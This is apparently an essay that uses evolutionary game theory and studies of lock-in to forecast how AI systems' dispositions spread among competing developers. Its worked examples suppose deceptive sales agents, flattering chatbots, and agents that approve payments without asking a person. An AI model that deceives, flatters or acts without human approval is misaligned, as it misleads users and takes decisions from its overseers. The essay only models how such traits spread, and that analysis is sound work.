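Selection is slow in these simulations because it weakens as the population approaches the favoured mixture. Lineages close to the best one grow almost as fast as it does, so the difference in growth rates becomes very small, and so does s. Lo and Zhao also describe a case where selection does not weaken in this way. People restore copies without regard to whether they helped, so helping only reduces a lineage's growth. If it does so by 5 per cent per generation and failures are rare, a fully helpful lineage shrinks over 50 generations to about 8 per cent of its former size relative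 to a fully selfish one. The selfish lineage's advantage stays near 0.05 throughout, so the simple rule applies.

The same thing happens when the mixture is a population of different types. Suppose two players of the same type, A or B, earn 1 each when they meet, but when an A meets a B, the A earns 4 and the B earns 3. Each type does best when it is rare. A's payoff advantage is 3 − 5x, where x is A's share of the population. The advantage is 2.95 when A's share is 1 per cent, 0.05 at 59 per cent and zero at 60 per cent. The population therefore gets near the mixture quickly, then approaches it slowly.

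Once it is there, it stays for a very long time if the population is large. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring studied how long one individual's strategy takes to reach fixation, meaning that it spreads to everyone, in the cases where it does. In each step of their model, one individual copies itself, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. In a population of N, a generation is about N steps.

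If the two strategies are equivalent, fixation takes N(N − 1) replacements, or 99 generations for a population of 100. If at least one strategy is evolutionarily stable on its own, the number of replacements grows only as N ln N. For example, if two A players earn 5 each, two B players earn 1 each, and in a mixed pair A earns 2 and B earns 3, Antal and Scheuring's approximation gives about 16 generations for a population of 100. But if the stable outcome is a mixture, the time grows exponentially with N. For the 60 per cent mixture above, their formulas give hundreds of millions of generations when N is 100, and the time increases about sevenfold for every ten individuals added.

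If honest and deceptive sales agents each do better when the other kind is common, a forecaster should expect both to remain and estimate their proportions rather than ask which will win. However, the expected time before chance eliminates one kind grows exponentially with the number of competitors, so one could disappear much sooner when only a handful of developers compete.

Antal and Scheuring also found that, in any given game, a successful takeover by a single A lasts as long on average as a successful takeover by a single B, although their probabilities differ. The rapid spread of a disposition through an industry therefore does not show that selection favoured it. When both strategies are stable, either takeover is quick if it happens, but its probability shrinks exponentially as the population grows.

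### Populations that only look settled

In ecology, a transient is the period before a system settles, while its state still depends on where it started. *Transient phenomena in ecology* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2018) defines a long transient as one in which the system stays in one pattern for so long that the pattern seems stable, then changes to another in much less time than the first pattern lasted.

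They describe two ways this happens. One is a "ghost" of a stable state that no longer exists. They compare a system's state to a ball on an uneven surface, where a stable state is a hollow that holds the ball. If changing conditions fill in the hollow until it becomes a nearly flat slope, the ball rolls away so slowly that an observer may think it is at rest. A native species can coexist with an invader in this way for many generations before the invader replaces it.

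The other is a "crawl-by", in which a system passes close to an unstable state and stays near it for a long time. This happens when nearly everyone in a population behaves alike and a better strategy exists but is extremely rare. Suppose one AI agent in a million has a disposition with an advantage of 0.1 per generation. The old disposition keeps more than 90 per cent of the population for 116 generations, then falls from 90 to 10 per cent in 44. If a generation lasted a week, the population would appear stable for more than two years and then change rapidly over ten months.

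Real transients vary greatly in length. Hastings and colleagues list a laboratory beetle population that stayed almost constant for about 15 generations before it began to swing widely, and European vole populations that kept one pattern for about 60 generations, or 30 years. *Long-living transients in ecological models* (Morozov, Feudel and colleagues, 2025) reports that such periods can last for hundreds of generations, and that the shift can come without any change in conditions or long after the change that caused it. A sudden change in how AI agents behave might therefore not be due to their most recent update.

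Researchers have mistaken temporary outcomes for stable ones in simulations of cooperation. In *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2023) placed players on grids and networks where each tended to copy neighbours who earned more. Such a population must eventually all cooperate or all defect, and then it stops changing because nobody has a different strategy to copy. For some payoffs, though, the two strategies coexisted for a time that became astronomically long as the population grew. Cheng and colleagues point out that many earlier studies had treated this coexistence as the stable result, some after running a simulation for 10,000 generations and averaging the next 1,000.

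That mistake would be harmless for someone predicting the next few years of AI, because a mixture that lasts 10,000 generations is the outcome that matters. The more serious error is to work out the final state correctly and then assume that the industry is already close to it.

### Fifty thousand generations of bacteria

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment shows how long adaptation can continue even when conditions hardly change. Since 1988 it has followed twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks with the same limited supply of sugar. In 2013, Lenski, Michael Wiser and Noah Ribeck reported on fitness over 50,000 generations, measured by having evolved bacteria compete with their ancestors. According to a follow-up paper, *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, they compared a curve that levels off at a maximum with a power law,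 which keeps rising ever more slowly. The power law fitted much better. The experiment had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted it, according to *The stagnation paradox*.

So even in a constant environment, with billions of fast-reproducing competitors, evolution had not reached a stable state after thousands of times as many generations as AI developers will get through in three years. The comparison is limited because bacteria have to wait for useful mutations to occur by accident, and part of the slowdown comes from each new mutation helping less than the ones before. Rising fitness also doesn't show how much the bacteria's behaviour is still changing. *The stagnation paradox* notes that evolved bacteria do better in competition with their ancestors but don't necessarily grow better alone.

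The experiment also shows why the unit of time matters. Fink and Manhart reanalysed its data twice, measuring fitness once per generation and once per growth cycle, the period between one supply of food and the next. Both measures showed the same long rise, but they ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every point. The ranking of AI lineages could also depend on the unit. A lineage that gains 0.3 on its rivals per release, with a release every three months, gains 1.2 a year. One that gains 0.5 per release but has only two releases a year gains 1.0.

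### When a few releases are enough

Selection works quickly when differences in fitness are large. With s = 2, a disposition goes from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in fewer than five generations, or about a year and a half at four months per generation. Selection also needs less time when a disposition starts out more common. If one system in five already has it, and it doubles relative to its rival with each release, it reaches 80 per cent in four releases. A harmful disposition can become common enough to worry about before it takes over completely.

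Lenski's bacteria show the same pattern. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, the beneficial mutations of roughly the first 2,000 generations had large effects, and fitness rose in steps. Fitness rose more slowly after that. A new industry may resemble those first generations more than the later ones, because its products still differ widely and its customers are only beginning to learn what they want.

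A single event can also change a population as much as many generations of selection. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, six lineages started at equal size, and the one that never helped people died out at the first shared failure, although selection among the others continued much longer. A ban, a scandal or a developer's decision to withdraw a model could remove a disposition just as abruptly.

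Such differences are most likely where customers or developers can see the disposition and care about it. A chatbot that refuses ordinary requests may lose most of its users within a release or two. But its willingness to help people even to its own detriment, in a situation that has never arisen, can hardly affect its sales. A disposition that spreads quickly because it belongs to a cheaper or more capable model can also disappear quickly when the next leading model has a different one.

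When a disposition only slightly affects success, its starting share matters much more than a few years of selection. With s at 0.05, nine releases raise a disposition's share from 1 per cent of systems to 1.6 per cent, or from 50 per cent to 61 per cent.

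## Check for several stable outcomes and early lock-in

Selection eventually brings a population to a stable outcome, but a game can have several, and the starting point may then decide which one the population reaches. The tit-for-tat game has two, cooperation and defection. With ten expected rounds, a large population moves towards cooperation only if more than one eighteenth of it (about 5.6 per cent) starts out playing tit-for-tat. Starting shares above this threshold form cooperation's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it, and those below form defection's.

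Suppose each point of payoff adds 0.05 to a type's growth rate per generation. A population that starts with 6 per cent tit-for-tat players reaches 90 per cent after about 60 generations. One that starts with 5 per cent falls to 0.1 per cent after about 127. The payoffs and the strength of selection are the same in both cases, so a forecaster who knew them exactly but could not tell 5 per cent from 6 could not predict the outcome.

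The threshold depends on how long partners stay together. With n expected rounds it is 1/(2n − 2), so tit-for-tat players must make up more than a sixth of the population at four rounds and more than half at two. The threshold also depends on the number of players, because nobody plays against themselves. With ten expected rounds in a population of N, tit-for-tat does better only when more than (N + 20)/18 players use it, which is at least 57 players out of 1,000, 7 out of 100, or 2 out of 5.

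Language models learn from human writing, as Millidge notes, and this could determine which stable outcome a population reaches. If that training made a tenth of new agents cooperate conditionally, the population in the ten-round game would start with enough of them to move toward cooperation. In a game with only one stable outcome, the same start would change how quickly the population reached it, but not the outcome itself.

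### Rare mistakes and the long run

When a game has two stable outcomes, economists have a way to choose between them. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) models a population in which strategies become more or less common according to their current success, but any player may also switch by accident in any period. H. Peyton Young published a similar theory the same year. Because accidents are always possible, the population eventually leaves every stable outcome, and the theory predicts how much of its time the population spends in each. An outcome is stochastically stable if the population still spends a sizeable part of its time there as accidents become vanishingly rare.

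Suppose five AI developers have agents that deal with one another. All five agents defect at first, and each developer copies whichever strategy earned more in the last generation. If one agent switches to tit-for-tat, it averages −1 per partner while the others average 0.75, so its developer switches back. If two switch in the same generation, they average 4.25 and the others 1.5, so the other developers switch too. Once all five play tit-for-tat, four have to defect at once before the group goes back to defecting, because two remaining tit-for-tat players would still earn more than three defectors.

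| Chance that a developer switches by accident, per generation | Average wait to leave defection | Average wait to leave cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 generations | 33,000 generations |
| 1% | 1,020 generations | 20 million generations |
| 0.1% | 100,000 generations | 200 billion generations |

In every row the industry spends more than 99.8 per cent of its time cooperating in the long run, so cooperation is the stochastically stable outcome. Rarer accidents increase that share, but they also delay the switch from defection to cooperation. At four months per generation, the industry takes about 15 years to leave defection in the top row and 340 years in the middle one. Over a three-year forecast, or nine generations, the chance of switching to cooperation is about 19 per cent if accidents happen 5 per cent of the time, and 0.9 per cent if they happen 1 per cent of the time.

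For two-strategy games like this one, the theory usually predicts that the strategy with the larger basin of attraction will prevail in the long run. Economists call this strategy risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a player who thinks each partner is equally likely to play either strategy. Tit-for-tat has the larger basin whenever partners expect more than two rounds. If they expect between 1.5 and two rounds, tit-for-tat is still stable, but defection prevails in the long run.

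### Counting the accidents

*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* (Ellison, 2000) gave general rules for these waits. *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Norman, 2003) sets out the two measures involved. The radius of an outcome is the smallest number of accidents that can push a population out of the outcome's basin. The coradius is the number needed to get into the basin from the worst possible starting point. For cooperation among the five developers, the radius is four and the coradius is two.

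If the radius is larger than the coradius, the population spends nearly all its time in that outcome in the long run. As accidents become rarer, the wait to reach it grows no faster than one over the accident rate, raised to the power of the coradius. With a coradius of two, making accidents ten times rarer makes the wait about a hundred times longer, as the lower rows of the table show.

Ellison's modified coradius takes account of intermediate stable states between one outcome and another. Suppose a lone tit-for-tat agent had a few loyal customers, so that its developer had no reason to switch back. The two accidents needed to change the industry could then happen at different times instead of at once. At a 1 per cent accident rate, the average wait would fall from 1,020 generations to about 50. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a developer that tries a disposition alone would have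 reason to switch back.

These calculations assume that accidents are equally likely in both directions. Norman reports that James Bergin and Barton Lipman challenged this assumption in 1996 by showing that the right accident rates can make any strict Nash equilibrium, one in which every player would do worse by switching, the long-run outcome. In the five-developer case, if defectors try cooperation in 0.1 per cent of generations and cooperators defect in 5 per cent, the industry would leave cooperation about once in 33,000 generations and leave defection about once in 100,000. It would therefore spend about three quarters of its time defecting. Norman adds that many economically motivated models of mistakes still favour the risk-dominant outcome. Even so, a long-run forecast about AI systems depends on how often developers depart from each convention, which nobody has measured.

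### When the long run comes soon

The wait grows quickly with population size. With 100 developers and a 1 per cent accident rate, seven would have to switch by accident in the same generation, which happens about once in 14,000 generations. With 1,000 developers, 57 would have to, which happens less than once in a trillion trillion generations. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) concludes more generally that when everyone in a large population deals with everyone else, history largely determines behaviour.

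He found the opposite when players deal only with a few neighbours. In a circle of 1,000 agents, each plays tit-for-tat or defection against the two beside it. An agent with one neighbour playing tit-for-tat earns 19 by playing tit-for-tat and 3 by defecting, so two adjacent tit-for-tat players keep their strategy and the agents on either side adopt it. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of switching by accident in each generation, two neighbours switch to tit-for-tat together somewhere in the circle about once in ten generations, and more often in a larger circle.

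Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, found the same divide in networks more generally, with well-connected networks changing slowly and poorly connected ones quickly. Agents that work mostly with a fixed set of suppliers might therefore settle on honest dealing much sooner than agents that trade with strangers in one global market. Real networks combine both kinds of contact. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, let each player respond to two neighbours and two people drawn at random, in a game where one convention had twice the payoff of the other. They proved that the better convention spreads quickly, however large the population, if players err more than 6.5 per cent of the time.

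*Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) shows that a large, fully mixed population can also move fast. In its model, one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders, usually picks the better strategy, and is more likely to err when the error costs less. The expected wait before the population moves grows exponentially with population size if the error rate is below a critical value, but stays under a fixed limit for any population size if the rate is above it.

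Kreindler and Young measure errors by the chance that a player picks the new strategy when everyone else uses the old one. If that chance is above about 12 per cent, even a slightly better strategy spreads quickly. At 5 per cent, their formula guarantees fast change if the payoff from coordinating on the new strategy is about 81 per cent higher than from coordinating on the old one. At that error rate, the change typically takes 20 to 50 periods, with each player reconsidering once per period on average.

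Tit-for-tat has a far larger advantage than that in the ten-round game. With an initial error rate of 1 per cent, a very large population in their model goes from universal defection to 90 per cent tit-for-tat in about four periods. When everyone defects, a player who tries tit-for-tat loses one point. Once 1 per cent have tried it, the expected loss falls to 0.82 and the chance of trying it rises to 2.3 per cent. As more players try it, the loss keeps shrinking and the chance keeps rising. If every player instead erred at a fixed 1 per cent whatever the loss, the share playing tit-for-tat would stay near 1 per cent for an extremely long time.

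So the same game with the same initial error rate can take four periods or trillions of generations, depending on whether players make less harmful mistakes more often. AI developers probably do, since they would rather experiment with a disposition that costs them a little than with one that ruins sales. Kreindler and Young also show that lasting differences between players have the same effect as errors, so an industry whose firms serve varied customers would escape a bad convention more easily than one whose firms are all alike. But the players in their model know what the whole population is doing or see a random sample of it, whereas a developer often cannot tell whether a rival's agents cooperate.

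Knowing the long-run outcome therefore gives little information about the path. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) compares two learning rules. Under one, a player weighs all the available actions, and under the other it compares its current action with one chosen at random. Both rules lead to the same long-run distribution but can behave very differently in the short and medium run.

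### Why stronger selection can slow things down

In *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012) found that stronger selection brings a population to its long-run state sooner in some games but not in others. They added mutation to a population of 100, so that neither strategy could disappear for good, and calculated the mixing time. This is the time until the chance of finding the population in any given state is close to its long-run value, whatever the starting point.

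In a game where each strategy does best when it is rare, the population has a single stable mixture. Stronger selection pulls the population towards that mixture faster, which shortens the mixing time. In a game where each strategy does best when it is common, stronger selection pulls the population faster towards whichever outcome is closer and then holds it there more tightly, so the mixing time gets longer. In this second game, the mixing time also grows exponentially with the size of the population.

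If 1,000 identical industries all started near the same outcome in the second game, about half would be near each outcome in the long run, because the game is symmetric. On the measure that Black and colleagues use, the industries have mixed when about 250 have crossed to the other outcome, and the mixing time is how long that takes. Under strong selection, each industry looks settled within a few generations, but the stronger the selection, the later the 250th crossing happens.

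The opposite holds for fixation in populations without mutation, where stronger selection speeds fixation when there are two rival outcomes and delays it when there is a stable mixture. Mixing time is the better measure when a lost disposition can come back. This is usually the case for AI, because developers can reintroduce an abandoned disposition at any time. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues argue that when mixing takes exponentially long, the long-run distribution becomes less appealing as a prediction, and the population's behavior before reaching it becomes the important part.

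### How early accidents fix a winner

In the tit-for-tat game, a strategy earns a higher payoff as more players use it. Many products also become more valuable as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how chance can then determine which product dominates the market.

In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time, choose one of two technologies and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer one technology and half the other, but each technology also becomes more valuable with each customer who adopts it. Customers know all of this and choose sensibly. An observer knows everything except the order in which the two kinds of customer arrive.

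Suppose customers choose between a frank chatbot and a flattering one. Each customer gets 5 points from the chatbot they naturally prefer or 2 from the other, plus 1 point for every earlier customer of the chatbot they choose. If the totals are equal, they choose the one they naturally prefer.

| Customer | Natural preference | Choice | Lead of the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flattering | Flattering | 1 |
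| 2 | Frank | Frank | 0 |
| 3 | Flattering | Flattering | 1 |
| 4 | Flattering | Flattering | 2 |
| 5 | Frank | Frank | 1 |
| 6 | Flattering | Flattering | 2 |
| 7 | Flattering | Flattering | 3 |
| 8 | Flattering | Flattering | 4 |
| 9 | Frank | Flattering | 5 |

Customer 9 prefers frankness, but the frank chatbot offers 5 + 2 = 7 points and the flattering one offers 2 + 6 = 8. The gap is wider for every later customer, so the flattering chatbot wins the rest of the market. If the first eight customers had arrived in the mirror-image order, with six preferring frankness, the frank chatbot would have won the rest instead.

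Until one chatbot leads by four, each customer moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* uses the standard gambler's ruin formula. By that formula, a flattering chatbot that leads by L has a chance of (L + 4)/8 of taking the market, which is 50 per cent at the start, 62.5 per cent after one favourable customer and 75 per cent after two. The contest lasts 16 customers on average.

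The winner need not be the better product. Suppose customers who prefer frankness value it at 7 points instead of 5, while the others stay as they were. A market locked into frankness would now give the average customer one point more than a market locked into flattery. Flattery still wins 40 per cent of the time, because customers who prefer frankness start choosing flattery once it leads by six, and it gains that lead by chance fairly often.

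Policy works only early, because the subsidy needed to win customers back grows with the leader's advantage. In the original example, once the flattering chatbot leads by four customers, a subsidy of a little over 1 point would bring frank-minded customers back. When it leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 97 points. Arthur's model gives the opposite result under diminishing returns, where each earlier customer makes a product slightly less attractive. If each customer subtracted a point instead of adding one, neither chatbot could lead by more than four, and after 1,000 customers the split would be within 0.2 percentage points of even.

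Two of Arthur's assumptions fit chatbots badly. His customers never switch, but people can change chatbots in an afternoon. And in the version with linearly rising payoffs, the benefit of popularity has no upper limit. If that benefit stopped growing at 2 points in the example, it could never outweigh the 3-point difference in taste, and both chatbots would survive. To forecast lock-in, someone would have to show that the benefit of popularity eventually exceeds the differences in customers' tastes.

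### The keyboard dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known supposed case of lock-in. In a 1985 article, the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout won through a few early advantages and the spread of touch-typing. Offices bought machines that typists already knew, and typists learned the layout that offices used. David cited US Navy tests from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days.

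In a 1990 article, "The Fable of the Keys", Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that the Navy tests were badly designed and saw signs that Dvorak had been involved in them. A 1956 government study had found that retraining was not worth the cost, since QWERTY typists also improved with further practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the story that the VHS videotape format beat a better rival, Betamax, which IIASA still tells as an example of Arthur's theory. They argued that VHS won because its tapes recorded for longer, which customers wanted.

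Liebowitz and Margolis later separated three situations that people call lock-in. In the first, the outcome depends on the past but is no worse than the alternatives. In the second, the outcome turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this when it mattered. In the third, which is the harmful kind, people could have known and avoided the inferior outcome. They think this third kind is rare, because anyone who sees a better alternative can profit by organising the switch through advertising, rental, or discounts for early users.

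Liebowitz and Margolis's argument gives more reason to doubt that lock-in does much harm than to doubt that starting points often matter. Drivers have to choose one side of the road, either side works, and the choice depends on history. AI dispositions could likewise settle into one of several conventions that are about equally profitable but treat people very differently. The profit motive they rely on would not correct such an outcome, because the people who would benefit from a change might not be the customers who pay.

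### What could lock in a disposition

Being common could plausibly make an AI system's disposition more successful, or help it spread, in four ways.

The most discussed route to early lock-in is training text, through which a popular chatbot's manner can reach later models. But copying alone does not lock anything in. If 30 per cent of the relevant training text comes from earlier models and the rest reflects stable human habits, an accidental 10-point rise in flattery shrinks to 3 points in the next generation and 0.9 in the one after. The rise would persist only if each point led to at least one point in the next generation, which might happen if developers collected popular answers rather than typical ones.

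Lock-in could also happen if people changed along with the models. "The Lock-in Hypothesis", a 2025 paper by Tianyi Qiu and co-authors, proposes that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them with added confidence, and then learn the strengthened beliefs again, so that opinions become less varied and false ones may become entrenched. Their simulations with language models produced this effect. In records of ChatGPT conversations, they also found sudden and lasting drops in the variety of ideas after new versions were released. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version also attracts different users and tasks, which could narrow the range of conversations without changing what people believe.

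Habit can cause lock-in on a smaller scale. A user who has spent two years with an encouraging assistant may find a blunt one unpleasant, and may have saved preferences and conversations that are hard to move. This ties users more firmly to the product than to the assistant's disposition, since the company can retrain the assistant while the users stay. Habit locks in the disposition only if users notice the change and object.

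Shared tools can be harder to change because many firms have to agree on them. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of lock-in, gives the example of railway track gauges. A gauge becomes more valuable to each railway as more connecting lines use it. Similarly, suppose most business software expected AI agents to approve payments without asking a person. An agent that stopped to ask would delay every transaction it handled, and its developer would lose customers even if most people preferred agents that asked. Any one firm would find it costly to change the software for everybody.

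The way developers train models can lock in a disposition without anyone choosing it. A developer that has built its tests, preference data and scoring rules around one style of behaviour finds it easier to improve that style than to start again. Other firms reuse the same public datasets and tests, and newcomers hire people who know them. A disposition that scores well on these tests then spreads with them, and developers who never test other dispositions have no evidence that those would do better. This kind of lock-in is the easiest to break, because a single firm can write a new test on its own.

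None of these sources lasts forever on its own, since old datasets fall out of use and software standards change. In his 2025 essay "Persistent Path-Dependence", the philosopher William MacAskill argues that technology may soon remove much of what normally erodes such arrangements. People die, institutions drift, and later generations change their minds, but AI systems could keep exact copies of a set of goals and enforce rules indefinitely. In the five-developer example, this would mean a sharp fall in the accident rate.

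Suppose accidents happened in 5 per cent of generations for the first three years, while the industry was still experimenting, and in 0.1 per cent afterwards. An industry that began with all five agents defecting would have a 19 per cent chance of switching to cooperation in those three years. If it did not switch, the average wait would then be about 33,000 years at four months per generation, even though the long-run theory selects cooperation.

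## Allow for chance when only a few developers compete

In the five-developer example, every developer copied whichever strategy had earned most, so a lone tit-for-tat agent always lost out. Companies also grow or fail for reasons unrelated to how their AI systems behave, such as a training run that goes wrong or a supplier that offers cheap chips. With only five competitors, this luck doesn't average out as it would with thousands, so a disposition can spread even if it hurts its developer.

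### The odds for a single newcomer

Patrick Moran proposed the standard model of this kind of luck in 1958. As in Antal and Scheuring's model, a copy of one of the N members replaces a random member at each step, and a member's chance of being copied is proportional to its fitness. In AI, a step could be one developer replacing its approach to some disposition with another developer's, usually but not always a more successful one. The process stops when all N members are the same type.

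Suppose one newcomer has fitness r and everyone else has fitness 1. Whenever the number of members of the newcomer's type changes, it is r times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. This is the gambler's ruin again, with one chip to start and odds of r to 1. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give the probability of fixation:

ρ = 1 / (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/rᴺ⁻¹) = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

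With N = 5 and r = 1.1, the terms in the first form are 1, 0.91, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.68. They add up to 4.17, so the newcomer has a 24 per cent chance of taking over. With r = 0.9 they add up to 6.24, and the chance is 16 per cent. If all members are equally fit, each term is 1 and the chance is 1/N.

| Members | Newcomer 10% less fit | Equally fit | Newcomer 10% fitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 33% | 37% |
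| 5 | 16% | 20% | 24% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 5% | 11% |
| 1,000 | about 2 in 10⁴⁷ | 0.1% | 9% |

In the bottom row, the less fit type never takes over in practice. A fitter newcomer usually dies out while its type is still rare, but a large population produces many newcomers, and eventually a fitter one takes over. Among five members, a 10 per cent disadvantage only lowers a lone newcomer's chance of taking over from 20 to 16 per cent. If two of the five already have the less fit disposition, that disposition has a 34 per cent chance of taking over. The rivals would have to be nearly three times as fit as a lone newcomer to reduce its chance to 1 per cent.

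This makes a takeover poor evidence about fitness. Suppose an observer thinks a new disposition is equally likely to be 10 per cent fitter or 10 per cent less fit than the old one. If it then spreads from one developer to all five, the odds that it was fitter are 24 to 16, so the observer should be 60 per cent confident that it was. A takeover by chance need not be slow, either. By Antal and Scheuring's formula, it takes four generations on average among five equally fit members, or 16 months if each generation lasts four months.

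### Stability in a small population

In 2004, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, rebuilt the definition of evolutionary stability around these odds. A strategy B is stable in a population of N if two things hold for every alternative A:

- A single A player among B players has lower fitness than they do.
- The chance that this A player's strategy takes over is below 1/N, which is what luck alone would give it.

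Maynard Smith's definition has no counterpart to the second condition, because in an infinite population a rare strategy that does worse disappears. Suppose two A players earn a each, two B players earn d each, and in a mixed pair A earns b and B earns c. The first condition becomes b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2). If the game has only a small effect on fitness, the second becomes a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

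For tit-for-tat (A) against constant defection (B) in the ten-round game, a is 20, b is −1, c is 3 and d is 0. With five players, the first condition is −4 < 3, which is true, so a lone tit-for-tat player does worse than the defectors. The second is 51 < 18, which is false. Defection, which is evolutionarily stable in a large population, therefore does not meet the definition at N = 5. Once there are at least two tit-for-tat players, they do so well against each other that a lone tit-for-tat player's overall chance of taking over exceeds one in five.

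For large populations the second condition reduces to what Nowak and colleagues call the one-third law. It applies when each strategy is the best reply to itself, so that A spreads only above some threshold share of the population. If that threshold is below one third, selection favours a lone A player replacing B. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, attribute the fraction to a newcomer meeting its own type a third of the time, on average, over the course of an invasion. Tit-for-tat's threshold in the ten-round game is one eighteenth, so it meets the condition. In large populations it does so whenever partners expect more than 2.5 rounds together. That figure rises to 4.5 rounds among five players and 8.5 among three. Between two players tit-for-tat never meets the condition, however many rounds they expect to play.

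All of this assumes weak selection. Nowak and colleagues write fitness as 1 − w + w × payoff, where w measures how much the game matters relative to everything else that affects success. Putting different values of w into their exact formula for five players shows how much the result depends on w.

| w | Fitness of a lone tit-for-tat player, relative to a defector | Chance that tit-for-tat takes over |
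|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 11% |

At w = 0.4 the lone cooperator does so badly in the first step that its chance of taking over drops below 20 per cent, and defection is stable again. A large population has a similar effect. At w = 0.1, a lone tit-for-tat player among 10,000 would take over less than once in a trillion attempts. Traulsen and Hauert explain that the one-third law needs N times w to be much smaller than 1, and that the replicator equation's prediction holds again when it is much larger than 1. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) likewise reports that under strong selection the finite-population test becomes the classical one. Under weak selection the law is quite general, although *Universality of weak selection* (2010) also discusses processes that violate it.

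So the law suits dispositions that hardly affect a developer's fortunes, and not ones such as refusing ordinary requests.

A strategy can also lose stability and then regain it as the number of competitors grows. In one of Taylor and colleagues' examples, two A players earn 2.9 each and two B players earn 2 each, but when A meets B, A earns 1.8 and B earns 2.2. B is stable with up to 9 competitors, unstable with 10 to 76, and stable again with 77 or more. A forecaster who has the payoffs right can therefore still get the answer wrong by misjudging the number of competitors.

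The random copying in these models also weakens the long-run prediction about the five developers. When they always copied the highest earner, accidental switches left them cooperating more than 99.8 per cent of the time. In the Moran process with w = 0.1, a lone defector has a 7 per cent chance of taking over a group of tit-for-tat players, while a lone tit-for-tat player has a 25 per cent chance of taking over a group of defectors. If accidental switches are rare and equally likely in either direction, the industry spends about 77 per cent of its time cooperating.

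### When harming a rival pays

In a small population, a competitor can get ahead by accepting a loss to harm its rivals, which biologists call spite. Suppose a developer loses 1 point by doing 10 points of damage, spread evenly over its rivals. With five developers, each rival loses 2.5 points, so the developer comes out 1.5 points ahead of them. With eleven, each rival loses 1 point and the developer breaks even with them. With a thousand, each rival loses about a hundredth of a point, so the developer ends up about 0.99 points behind.

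The economist Mark Schaffer extended Maynard Smith's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy to finite populations in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (1988). He then applied the idea to companies in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989). Milton Friedman had conjectured that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profit. Schaffer showed that this fails when firms have market power. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if this costs its rivals more profit, it is still more likely to survive than they are.

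Fernando Vega-Redondo derived a version of this result in 1997, which *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) explains and tests. Firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. After each round, every firm copies the output of the firm that earned most. In the paper's experiment, three firms have no production costs and the price is 120 minus total output. If each makes 30 units, the price is 30 and each earns 900. No firm can then earn more by changing only its own output.

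Now one firm raises its output to 35. The price drops to 25, so this firm earns 875 and the others 750. It earns less than before, but it has the highest profit in the market, so the others copy it. This repeats until each firm makes 40 units and the price is zero. A firm that then cuts back to 35 earns 175 while the other two earn 200, so the others don't copy it.

Apesteguia and colleagues had 45 students play this game in groups of three for 60 rounds. The students did not know the formula but saw everyone's choices and earnings. When the firms were identical, average output was 34.1, between the equilibrium of 30 and the imitation result of 40. The most common choice was 40, and profits were about 40 per cent below the equilibrium level.

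For AI, the result depends on whether a developer's success is relative to its rivals'. It is relative when investors, engineers and chip suppliers move towards the leader, or when developers copy whoever is ahead. The result applies less if outsiders can enter, since they have suffered none of the damage and gain on everyone, or if the damage hits only one rival, because the unharmed rivals then gain most. The damage also need not hurt the public. In the output game, for example, buyers got the product for free.

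The public may do less well where developers compete by shortening safety tests or spending more on a race. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* finds that when entry is costly, evolutionarily stable players in a small population join contests more often and put in more effort than players at a Nash equilibrium. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's definition to small groups such as neighbouring countries. Players with the preferences that survive there reject some peaceful divisions that ordinary equilibrium players would accept. Both results are reasons not to apply the hopeful forecast unchanged to a market of three or five developers. Selection may still lead two AI lineages to undermine each other, even if both would gain from dealing fairly.

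### Values that ride on other advantages

Biologists say a gene hitchhikes when it spreads because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome. An AI system's values can spread in a similar way. If a lineage wins because its developer had more computing power, better staff or an earlier release, its values become common whether they helped, hurt or made no difference.

If one of five competing lineages is twice as fit as the others because of its computing power, it has a 52 per cent chance of replacing them all. A disposition that cuts its fitness by 10 per cent lowers that chance to 47 per cent. The disposition is still almost three times as likely to spread to the whole population as it would be in a lineage without the computing advantage, where its chance is 16 per cent. In the Price equation, the disposition would have a positive covariance with success, although it caused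 none of that success.

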